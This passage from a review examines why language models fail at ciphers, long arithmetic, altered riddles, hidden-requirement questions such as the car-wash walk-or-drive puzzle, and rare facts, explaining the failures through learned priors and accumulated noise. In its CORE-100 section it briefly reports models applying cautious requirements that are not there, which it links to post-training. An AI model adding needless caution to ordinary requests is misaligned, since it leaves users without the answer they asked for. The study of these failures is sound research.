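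To test this, Li and colleagues added noise to the 40 most predictable texts so that the models could rely less on meaning. Accuracy fell from 59% to 25% for Claude 3.5 and from 24% to 6% for o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model. Noise can also make a text harder to split into familiar tokens, so a prior may not explain the whole drop.

These tests date from 2024 and early 2025. Nobody seems to have varied the probability of the answer in this way in tests of the reasoning models of 2026.

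### Errors from accumulated noise

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose an explanation based on small errors in attention rather than on the probability of the answer. Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Each step in adding two long numbers requires attention to only two digits and a carry. If the model gives slightly too much weight to other tokens, the resulting errors can add up over a long input. Raju and Netrapalli assume that the model writes a wrong token once the total error crosses a threshold.

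Their derivation treats the largest error during a task as an arrow with *q* independent components. Each component follows a bell curve centred on zero, whose width grows in proportion to the length of the task, *c*. The accuracy is then the probability that the arrow stays shorter than the threshold:

accuracy = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2)

Here Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function, which covers only part of the same integral. The researchers fit two numbers, *r* and *q*, to each model and task. They interpret *r* as the noise rate per token and *q* as roughly the number of plausible wrong alternatives to the right token.

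When *q* is 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)). The table below uses this version with an invented *r* of 0.0001. For comparison, the last column assumes that each step has an independent 0.46% chance of failing, which gives the same accuracy at length 100:

| Length | Accumulated noise | Independent slips |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | over 99.9% | 91% |
| 50 | 98% | 79% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
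| 200 | 22% | 40% |

Accumulated noise leaves short tasks almost untouched and then causes a steep fall. Raju and Netrapalli report that independent slips fit their data poorly.

The experiments tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all with reasoning switched on, using about 200,000 prompts. The eight tasks were reversing a list, applying a chain of linear functions, choosing the non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum, solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, multiplying, adding binary numbers, and adding decimal numbers with and without a prescribed method. The formula matched the models' accuracy well in nearly every case. The prompts for the non-adjacent numbers task and the Tower of Hanoi included the whole algorithm, so failing to find a method cannot explain why accuracy fell with length on those tasks.

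The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ordinary addition at all. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model switched methods depending on the length of the numbers. When they made it break each number into digits and follow a fixed procedure, its accuracy fitted the formula.

A good fit is only moderate evidence for the proposed cause, since two adjustable numbers can match many smooth declines. Raju and Netrapalli also tried a version in which errors at different tokens are uncorrelated, so that the width of the bell curves grows with the square root of length. This version fitted equally well on average, so the data do not show how the noise accumulates. They prefer the correlated version because it gives smaller values of *q*, which are easier to interpret.

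Raju and Netrapalli also tried to reduce the noise. They told Flash to write numbers as polynomials before multiplying them. This attaches a label such as *x*³ to each digit, which should help the model attend to the right one. Flash then multiplied more accurately than Pro did with an ordinary prompt. Their account predicts this result, although the new prompt also changed the multiplication method.

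Longer texts do not always reduce accuracy much. In Li and colleagues' cipher test, o1's accuracy fell from 48% on the shorter texts, which averaged 70 characters, to 34% on the longer ones, which averaged 182. Claude 3.5's accuracy fell only from 49% to 48%, so most of its errors must have had another cause, such as failing to identify the cipher.

### Mistakes that follow mistakes

If every step had the same independent chance *p* of being right, the chance of getting all *t* steps right would be *p*ᵗ. A model would have a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and about 693 at 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this relationship in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, then show that accuracy per step does not stay constant.

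In one experiment, models used a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, a model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time. But without a chain of thought, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake, and accuracy on individual turns kept falling.

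To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. The largest models had almost no trouble at turn 100 when the history was error-free, so length alone was not the problem. But they too did worse when it contained errors. The researchers' explanation, which is close to the learned-prior hypothesis, is that a model trained to continue text learns that a record full of errors probably continues with more errors.

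Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, by contrast, kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. They also started a new chain of thought in each turn, without seeing the previous ones, and did not refer back to their earlier answers. Removing the history also helped models without reasoning.

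*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) looked for the same effect within a single long answer. It tested more than 50 models, including reasoning models, on six tasks whose answers a program can check piece by piece. When 15% of the pieces so far were wrong, the next one was right only about half the time.

That correlation could arise because some problems are harder than others. Amit and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on replacing every letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G), a task in which each letter of the answer is independent of the rest. They corrupted or corrected earlier letters in a model's answer and had the model regenerate a later letter. Corrupting the earlier letters lowered accuracy, and correcting them raised it by a smaller amount. The correctness of the whole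 answer so far mattered about twice as much as that of the last ten letters.

Sinha and colleagues found no such dependence in reasoning models, but their models reasoned again before each short answer. Amit and colleagues examined long final answers, which a model writes in one go after it finishes reasoning. New reasoning before each answer may keep earlier mistakes from affecting it, but a mistake within an answer can still affect the rest of that answer.

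### Noise and prior together

Raju and Netrapalli also expect errors to cluster, because a faulty attention weight stays faulty throughout an answer. But in their account the errors share a cause, and one need not produce the next. The DNA experiment changed only the text, not the network's parameters, and accuracy still changed, so the wrong letters themselves must have influenced what followed. In the same experiment, the separate effect of length levelled off, with 95% of the drop complete after about 67 letters, whereas the noise in Raju and Netrapalli's formula keeps growing. This counts against noise that grows without limit in this task, but it does not contradict their accuracy curves, because a longer answer offers more chances for at least one error even if the risk per letter is constant.

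Unlike a text prior, the noise formula predicts the same accuracy for all inputs of the same length, however probable the answer is. It would need a different *r* or *q* for "mariner" than for "xcbrouw" to explain why GPT-4 decoded common words so much more often. Raju and Netrapalli's tests could not reveal such a difference because nearly all of them used numbers or other items with no familiar sequence for a prior to favour. A prior over words cannot explain the whole pattern either, because GPT-4's accuracy on the same words fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12.

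Random noise and a prior should also produce different wrong answers, because noise should push a model towards common and uncommon text alike, while a prior should push it towards common text. Averaging over many inputs also removes random noise but leaves a consistent preference. In the random-string test by Cheng and colleagues, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 strongly favoured a shift of 3, possibly because that is the shift in Caesar's traditional cipher.

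Taking a majority vote over several attempts is a less useful test, because a text prior and a faulty attention weight would both cause similar errors each time. Sinha and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that voting helped only slightly, which rules out errors that vary independently between attempts but doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

The two explanations are compatible under Bayes' rule, with the noise in the steps determining how strong the evidence is. If the steps are noisy, the letters S, T, A, Z are weak evidence for "STAZ", and the much more common "STAY" can end up more probable. More reliable steps raise the likelihood ratio, as extra practice did in the "chanted" example, and so weaken the prior's influence without changing the prior.

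This combined account predicts that unreliable steps should do the most damage when the answer is improbable. o1-preview's performance is consistent with this, since it was worse at rot-12 than at rot-13 only when the messages were less probable. However, its accuracy on probable messages was so high that a small difference might not have been visible. Prabhakar and colleagues' regression has the same form as the combined account, with the answer's probability and the difficulty of the steps adding on the log-odds scale. But logistic regression assumes that its terms add this way, so a good fit does not show that GPT-4 combines the two by Bayes' rule.

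## Experiments with familiar problems that have been altered

In the cipher experiments, the correct answer was an unlikely string of words. Researchers can create a similar conflict with ordinary words by changing a well-known problem so that its usual answer is wrong. The correct answer may be a common word, such as "Monday", but still be unexpected because the question looks like a trick riddle. The prior here is the probability of an answer given the familiar parts of the problem, and the changed detail is the evidence. If the learned-prior hypothesis is right, models should tend to give the usual answer, especially when the problem is very familiar and the change is easy to overlook.

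This prior is harder to measure than the one in the cipher experiments. The number of times "Monday" appears in a corpus is a poor measure of how strongly a particular riddle suggests a different answer. Most of the studies below infer the prior from the model's answers to related questions.

### Changed rules and believable conclusions

In an early version of this method, Zhaofeng Wu and co-authors in 2023 compared ordinary tasks with counterfactual versions, which change one background assumption but need much the same procedure. For example, 15 + 16 is 31 in ordinary arithmetic but 32 in base 9, where a column carries over at nine instead of ten. GPT-4 and other models generally performed above chance on the counterfactual versions but much worse than on the ordinary ones. Lower accuracy alone does not show that the models were biased toward the usual answer, because base 9 arithmetic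 is also a much rarer task, and task frequency affects accuracy.

Psychologists had long known of a related effect in people. In 1983, Jonathan Evans and co-authors showed that people accept invalid arguments more readily when they believe the conclusion. An example of such an argument is "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but does not follow, since the same reasoning would prove that cows are flowers. Lampinen and co-authors (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, found the same effect in language models.

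In Bayesian terms, the believability of the conclusion is the prior and the form of the argument is the evidence. But "roses are flowers" is true, unlike "cows are flowers", and it also appears more often in text. Experiments of this kind therefore cannot easily distinguish a bias towards known facts from a bias towards common word sequences.

### Riddles with the trick removed

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy comes to town on Friday, spends three days there and leaves on Friday. The solution is that his horse is named Friday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, three days after Friday, so the question no longer needs a clever answer.

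Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times, with a one-sentence explanation. A hundred adults each answered three real riddles and three altered ones on paper, with no time limit. These are the results for the two groups and some of the individual models:

| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.8% | 48.3% |
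| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% involved looking for a trick. The scoring accepted any answer that made logical sense, so the low scores do not come from marking clever but valid answers as wrong. In the experiment's cowboy question, for instance, an answer that named the horse Sunday was still accepted if it also gave Monday as the day the man left.

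To find out whether models had memorised the riddles, Fascendini and colleagues gave them the first 40% of each riddle's words and asked for the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word. When models recalled a riddle better, they tended to be more accurate on the original and less accurate on the altered version. Each standard deviation increase in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 for the original and by 0.76 for the altered riddle.

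A prior should have this effect, just as a preference for "30" helps a model count lists of 30 and hurts it on lists of 29. The recall test also measures familiarity separately from the errors that familiarity is meant to explain. But the effect is modest. Multiplying even odds by 0.76 lowers accuracy from 50% to 43%, while the average gap between real and altered riddles was 34 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro also recalled the riddles well and still detected the change, which in Bayesian terms means that its evidence outweighed the prior.

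The comparison with people is less clear than the reversed scores suggest. The researchers left out the few answers from participants who already knew the riddle, so they were comparing models that had memorised many of the riddles with people who mostly had to solve them from scratch. Someone who has heard the cowboy riddle many times might also say "the horse is called Friday" before noticing the word "Monday", but the experiment does not test this.

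### Models that reason before answering

None of the nine models used a thinking mode, in which a model writes a long chain of thought before answering. Fascendini and colleagues disabled it for Qwen3.5 and ran the others at their default settings. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with thinking on, but other researchers have tested reasoning models on similar problems.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, with details changed so that the answer changed. The leading models solved the original puzzles almost perfectly. On the variants, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 got 59.7% right, compared with 29.5% for GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering. The gaps were smaller for Google (58.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 48.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash) and Anthropic (54.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 46.3% for Claude 3.5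 Sonnet). Because each pair consists of two different models, reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference.

In one riddle, a condemned man must choose between a room full of fire, a room full of armed guards and a room of lions that have not eaten for three years. The lions are dead, so he should choose their room. One variant changes the three years to three days. One model still chose the lions, on the grounds that after three days they would be dead or too weak to attack.

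*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports a similar experiment with "unpuzzles", which are famous puzzles made trivial by a small change. Reasoning models did better than other models but still gave the original puzzle's solution about a fifth of the time.

A long chain of thought can also lead a model back to the familiar problem. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) gives an example based on Fibonacci's rabbits, a puzzle in which a breeding pair multiplies month by month. In the altered version, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A model without reasoning answered correctly. The reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning as trivial, decided that the rabbits must be temporarily infertile, and calculated the usual Fibonacci sequence.

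Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, tested eight models on probability problems, with and without a chain of thought. Average accuracy was 96% on 50 textbook exercises and 59% on 20 problems with counterintuitive answers. A chain of thought helped nearly every model on the counterintuitive problems but made little difference on the textbook exercises. Disguising classic paradoxes without changing the mathematics also lowered accuracy by more than 20%, so the familiar form had been helping the models.

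In one problem, the familiar answer was wrong. In the well-known Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a sheep. Switching to the remaining door then wins two times out of three. Avena and colleagues changed the goal. The contestant wants one particular sheep, which the host cannot tell from the other, and the host happens to reveal the ordinary one. The three possibilities for the contestant's first door are as follows:

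- If it hides the wanted sheep, the host always reveals the ordinary one.
- If it hides the car, the host reveals the ordinary sheep half of the time.
- If it hides the ordinary sheep, the host cannot reveal it.

The doors were equally likely at the start to hide the wanted sheep, so the odds are now 2 to 1 that it is behind the first door. The contestant therefore has a two-thirds chance of winning by staying, but several models answered "switch".

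### Should you walk to the car wash?

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The four chatbots in the original post all recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only five of 53 models in a later test answered correctly every time.

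The question is new, but part of it is very familiar, because people walk short distances and drive long ones for most errands. The purpose of this trip should override that pattern because it requires bringing the car, but the prompt never states this requirement. Li and colleagues found a way to measure separately how the distance and the unstated requirement affect the answer.

They asked seven open-weight models about car washes at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and about coffee shops at the same distances. Driving is always right for the car wash, while the best way to reach a coffee shop depends on how far it is. After each question, they inserted "Final:" at the start of the reply and recorded the probabilities the model gave to WALK and DRIVE as its next word. The models wrote no intermediate steps, so the results describe their immediate answers. The score was the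 log-odds of walking:

*s* = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score favours walking. Bayes' rule divides the score for the car wash into two parts. With *d* for the distance and *g* for the goal of washing the car,

log [P(walk | *d*, *g*) / P(drive | *d*, *g*)] = log [P(walk | *d*) / P(drive | *d*)] + log [P(*g* | walk, *d*) / P(*g* | drive, *d*)]

The first term on the right is the prior, the preference for walking based on distance alone. The coffee-shop questions provide an estimate of it. The second term is the evidence from the goal.

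A model that fully accounted for the task would set P(*g* | walk, *d*) to zero, because the goal is impossible to achieve on foot. The logarithm would be minus infinity, so no prior could make walking the answer. In practice, the score for the car wash would be far below zero at every distance, and a graph of it against distance would be flat. If the evidence is imperfect, the second term is a finite negative number. Adding it to the prior term lowers the score but leaves the effect of distance visible.

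The models showed this second pattern. Their preference for walking to the car wash weakened with distance much as their preference for walking to the coffee shop did. The two curves had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.97, and the car-wash curve was lower by an average of 2.0 to 10.1, depending on the model. At the question's usual short range, six of the seven models favoured walking. They switched to driving only once the distance reached somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, although distance should make no difference.

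Two similar questions, about filling up at a petrol station and replacing a flat tyre, gave similar curves. The tyre question is a poor test, though, because driving on a flat tyre can damage the wheel, and the researchers list driving on one elsewhere as an example of an invalid action.

The same approach also worked when the models usually answered correctly. In one test, Li and colleagues varied the price at a cheap shop that could not provide the service the customer needed. The price still affected the scores, but five of the six models chose the right shop at every price because the evidence was strong enough to outweigh that effect.

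### Why one model said "drive"

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, favoured driving in all six wordings of the car-wash question. Its scores at 10 metres show why:

| Model | Coffee shop | Car wash | Difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −13.9 | Walk |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −8.8 | Walk |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −1.9 | Walk |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −3.0 | Drive |

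If these are natural logarithms, GPT-OSS-20B gave odds of about 100 to 1 in favour of walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away, while GPT-OSS-120B gave only about 2.5 to 1. Adding the goal of washing the car moved the larger model's odds to about 8 to 1 in favour of driving. The same shift would not have overcome the smaller model's prior, because 4.6 − 3.0 = +1.6, or about 5 to 1 in favour of walking. The goal shifted Qwen3-4B's odds much more than either of theirs, but its initial odds in favour of walking were so high that it still gave the wrong answer.

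GPT-OSS-120B therefore answered correctly mainly because its prior was weak. Its score for the car wash fell as the distance increased, which should not have happened if the model had recognised that the car must be there. The same researchers built a 500-question benchmark of everyday constraints. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest accuracy of 14 models on the questions where a hidden requirement applied.

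These measurements fit the as-if reading but have weaknesses. A high correlation means that two curves have similar shapes, but the gap between them can still vary. For Qwen3-8B, the gap was 8.8 at 10 metres but averaged 4.9 over all distances. Bayes' rule does not require a constant gap, since the evidence from the goal may depend on the distance. However, a system that added up a score for each cue would produce similar curves without doing Bayesian inference.

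The coffee-shop questions may also measure the prior imperfectly because they differ from the car-wash questions in more than the hidden requirement. When Li and colleagues hid or replaced only the goal in the car-wash question, the effects were mostly smaller than when they changed the distance, and varied in direction. Some of the gap between the curves may therefore come from other differences in wording.

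The experiment also does not show that the prior is specifically about text. Walking to a café 10 metres away is sensible advice, so a model's preference for it could come from knowledge about errands or from common phrases. Both are learned expectations, but only the second is a prior over word sequences in the narrow sense.

### Problems with and without the hidden requirement

A model can also get the car-wash question right by always recommending the car. To detect this, a test needs a second question in which walking is correct, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions, called CORE-100. In one pair, replacing "couch" with "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. Human raters confirmed that each change reversed the better choice.

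The table shows how often the raters and some of the ten models tested chose the action that the hidden requirement calls for. That action is correct in the first column and wrong in the second.

| | Requirement present | Requirement removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
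| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

The raters' scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only the pairs on which raters agreed. Every model made more errors in the second column than in the first. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it applied one that wasn't there in 18% of its answers. A preference for convenient options such as walking cannot explain these errors. The models may also have learned to expect that everyday questions of this kind call for the more careful option, or post-training may have made them cautious. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

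Questions like the car wash question, in which an object has to be at the destination, were still the hardest. The ten models answered 73% of these correctly, compared with 92% or more for every other kind of requirement. When the question was whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, they recommended driving only 46% of the time.

A language model used as a grader can make the same error. When its grading instructions mentioned the hidden requirement, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in the versions without that requirement.

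### What structured prompts changed

Prompts can make the hidden requirement explicit before a model answers. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times under each of six conditions. Without instructions, the model always recommended walking. Providing information about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, raised accuracy to 30%. Telling the model to describe the situation, task, action and result raised it to 85%.

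The written answers suggest how this worked. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones. Once the model had written that the car must go, that sentence became part of the text it was continuing and made the evidence for driving much stronger. When Jo followed up the wrong answers to the bare question by asking how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected its recommendation 95% of the time.

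The order of the steps also matters. A follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), tested the same instructions on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Given the instructions alone, the model answered correctly in all 100 trials. When they were part of a prompt of more than 60 lines for an interview-coaching product, it answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one user profile and six of 20 with another. The longer prompt encouraged the model to lead with its main point. In one case, it answered "Short answer: Walk" before writing an analysis that correctly identified the need for the car.

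Jo did not test Sonnet 4.6 without the framework, so the perfect score may be partly due to the newer model. Both studies also used only the question whose correct answer is to drive, so a prompt that merely biased the model toward driving would have scored just as well.

Li and colleagues used their pairs to check for this. On the log-odds scale, a prompt can increase the effect of the requirement, or it can push the model towards the careful option in both versions. Only the first is an improvement in reasoning. They tried three prompts on four models, asking each model to think step by step, list the conditions for reaching the goal, or break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a statistically reliable gain. Breaking the goal into steps widened the gap between DeepSeek R1's two columns by 4 percentage points.

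Listing the conditions made GPT-5.4 choose the careful option 5 points more often when that option was wrong, with almost no change when it was right. The same prompt had raised the model's score by 9 points on the 500-question benchmark. A fourth prompt told models to imagine that the main object or place in the question was unavailable. It made DeepSeek R1 wrongly apply a requirement 31 points more often, without improving its other answers.

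Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, obtained larger gains on a different test. They wrote 1,145 requests that cannot be carried out, such as moving water with a slotted spoon, and added numbers that invite calculation. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, refused only 54.8% of them. The researchers selected requests that had caused failures, so this figure does not estimate how often models fail in everyday use. All three of their warning prompts substantially increased correct refusals, but they may also have made the models reject reasonable requests. The test could not detect this because it contained no feasible versions of the requests.

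They also found that more numbers in a request made models less likely to avoid the trap. For four models, they retested cases in which the model had identified the problem but complied anyway. When asked about the relevant fact without the surrounding task, the models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. In these cases the models could supply the fact but did not act on it. This was already likely because they had identified the problem in the original task.

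### Stored answers, misquoted puzzles and human habits

A simpler explanation for many of these errors is that the model retrieves a stored answer. The riddle experiment supports this, since better recall was associated with more errors on the altered versions. According to *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, when o3 and DeepSeek R1 got unpuzzles wrong, they usually gave the solution to the original puzzle. Retrieval is compatible with a learned prior, because a memorised question and its answer form a word sequence to which the model assigns a very high probability.

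But retrieval does not explain why models get the car wash question wrong. When the question appeared, there was no famous puzzle whose answer was "walk". The models' scores also changed gradually with distance, whereas a stored answer should either come up or not. The question has since been discussed so widely that newer models may have memorised the correct answer, "drive", which is another reason to test pairs.

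The model's answer may instead reflect a sensible guess that the user has misquoted a famous problem. One variant in Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' test places three ants on the corners of a triangle and has them "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they all walk the same way and cannot collide. In the original, each ant picks a direction at random and the probability of a collision is ¾. One model's response explicitly interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction" and gave the answer ¾. Since the wording is odd, a person who knew the puzzle might well do the same.

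Bayes' rule can justify such a guess. If 19 of every 20 users who write this sentence have misremembered the original, the original's answer is what the user wants 95% of the time. Correcting a typing error is useful for the same reason. Fascendini and colleagues consider a related defence, that looking for a trick is rational if questions worded like riddles nearly always contain one. They reply that the models still fail to check whether the question needs a trick. But this defence restates the explanation that the learned-prior hypothesis gives.

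Misquotation is a less convincing explanation in other cases. "Permanently infertile" is hard to read as a slip, and a question about how to get to a car wash is not a misquoted puzzle. A model that interpreted the change as a mistake could also point it out, but in the unpuzzle experiment, models sometimes reproduced the old solution without mentioning that the question had changed. Models had less chance to mention a change in the riddle experiment, because they had to give one definitive answer and a single sentence of explanation.

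People make similar errors when they have strong expectations. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios. In one, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader is asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. It gets colder, because it isn't on the stove, and 79% of people answered correctly. When the scenario used stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% did. People associate stew with stoves much more than they do coffee, and this led them to answer as if the stew were on the stove.

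Across problem types, people's accuracy correlated at 0.89 with the scores of Gemma 4 12B, the model that matched them best. A second group of participants tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again, so inattention does not explain them. People did well on altered riddles, perhaps because few of them knew the originals, but badly on scenarios that resembled something they knew well.

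The resemblance between people and models makes it harder to treat these errors as peculiar to systems trained on next-word prediction, though it does not show that either applies Bayes' rule. Common wording alone does not explain the resemblance. The models' answers still predicted people's answers after Studdiford and Lupyan accounted for how common the three-word sequences in each prompt were and how low a probability GPT-2 assigned to the text. The strongest models resembled people less because they avoided many of the shared mistakes. DeepSeek R1 got 90% of the questions right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, compared with 71% for people.

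## Factual questions and the frequency of facts in training text

Unlike the altered riddles and errands, which contained nearly everything needed to answer them, factual questions usually require a model to have learned the answer in training. If a fact rarely appeared in the training text, the model may not know it, or may know it and still give a more common answer. The learned-prior hypothesis is mainly about this preference for common answers, but many studies of rare facts measure only whether a model knows them.

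### Birthdays of public figures

McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the birthdays of public figures, whom they divided into four groups by how often each name appears in C4. GPT-4 got 99% right for the group mentioned most often and 23% for the group mentioned least, while GPT-3.5 got 99% and 9%. All the birthdays are on Wikipedia, so a model that could look them up would have answered easily.

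McCoy and colleagues predicted that input probability would matter here, unlike in most of their tasks. No rule connects a name with a date, so the likelihood, P(name | date), depends on how often the two appear together in the training text. The likelihood singles out one date for a celebrity, but it is almost flat for someone who rarely appears in that text, so many dates remain possible.

GPT-4 gave the birth date of the Dutch cyclist Jacques Hanegraaf as 16 November 1960. The correct date is 14 December 1960. Since the year was right, GPT-4 probably had some information about him, but not enough to give the exact date.

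Like the comparisons of common and rare tasks, this result fits the theory but only weakly supports a prior over word sequences. An obscure person's birthday is no rarer as a date than a celebrity's, so accuracy falls because the model has weaker evidence for the answer, not because its prior against the answer is stronger.

### Early corpus studies

Researchers had already found similar effects by counting facts in training text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters and public training text, answered 25% of quiz questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

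People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training text, so questions about rare facts do not seem to be inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell substantially on the questions that had originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that those documents had caused the higher accuracy.

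Counts of documents that mention only the subject or only the answer stopped correlating with accuracy when the questions were limited to those whose subject and answer appeared together fewer than five times. For such questions, knowing how often Florence appears in a corpus does not help predict whether a model knows that a particular person was born there.

*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, does arithmetic better with numbers that are common in its training text. After seeing two solved examples, the model was 78 percentage points more accurate at multiplication when the first number was among the most common 10% than when it was among the least common 10%. For addition, the gap was 17 points. Even the "rare" numbers appeared millions of times in the training text.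 Common numbers are often small or round, which makes them easier to multiply, so frequency may not explain the whole gap. When converting decades to years, which only requires appending a zero, the model did almost equally well on common and rare numbers.

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing a prior in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*. They asked models whether one statement follows from another, after randomly replacing the verb phrase in the first so that the second almost never followed. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" does not imply "George Bush is a politician from Texas", although the second statement is true. LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to accept such an inference when they had separately labelled the conclusion true.

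The models were also 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly accept an inference when the first statement's verb phrase was less common than the second's in a large collection of books. Favoring inferences from rarer to more common wording often gives the right answer, because specific terms are usually rarer than the general terms they imply, as with "sprint" and "run".

In both cases, a logically irrelevant factor made the models more likely to accept a conclusion, as a prior would. LLaMA and PaLM were trained only on next-word prediction, so post-training cannot be the sole cause. However, McKenna and colleagues identified familiar conclusions by prompting the models, not by counting statements in the training text, so a bias towards statements the models judge true could again explain the result.

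### Rare facts in later models

Developers of commercial models rarely disclose their training text. *Blind Men and the Elephant*, a 2026 benchmark that tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about obscure knowledge, therefore treats its findings on frequency as associations. *NanoKnow* (2026) avoids this problem by using nanochat, a small model with public training text. Accuracy was more than twice as high on questions whose answers appeared in more than 50 training documents as on those whose answers appeared in one to five.

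Accuracy also tended to rise with frequency when the researchers gave the model text containing the answer, so missing knowledge is a less likely explanation there. A preference for familiar answers would explain the pattern, but texts about well-known subjects may also be easier to understand.

Larger models answer more questions about rare facts correctly, but they still do worse on rare facts than on common ones. In their review *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude that larger models do better on average but still fail on rarely mentioned knowledge. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* also describes a persistent gap, citing studies from 2023 and 2024. Supplying the missing information helps, as in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026), where a system that retrieved relevant documents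 from the model's own training data did significantly better on rare facts.

### Are the wrong answers more popular?

To test for a prior, researchers also need to know which wrong answers models give. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured each answer's popularity by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover it. They also counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the answer and the subject of the question.

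Between 40% and 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were more popular than the correct ones, depending on the type of question. Ni and colleagues conclude that models favour familiar names when they make mistakes. But 40% is less than half, so it is no sign of a general preference. The typical popularity scores differ just as much:

| Questions ChatGPT got wrong | Median popularity of the correct answer | Median popularity of ChatGPT's answer | Different answers as a share of all wrong answers |
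|---|---|---|---|
| Film directors | 21 | 5 | 79% |
| Singers and bands | 31.5 | 39 | 82% |
| Players' birthplaces | 75 | 186 | 13% |

ChatGPT's wrong directors were typically much more obscure than the right ones. Its wrong birthplaces were mostly well-known cities, often the same few. Accuracy was lowest on birthplaces. This fits the Bayesian account, in which the prior matters most when a model has little evidence. A big city is also a sensible guess because many players come from big cities, so the prior may reflect where players are born as well as how often a city's name appears in print.

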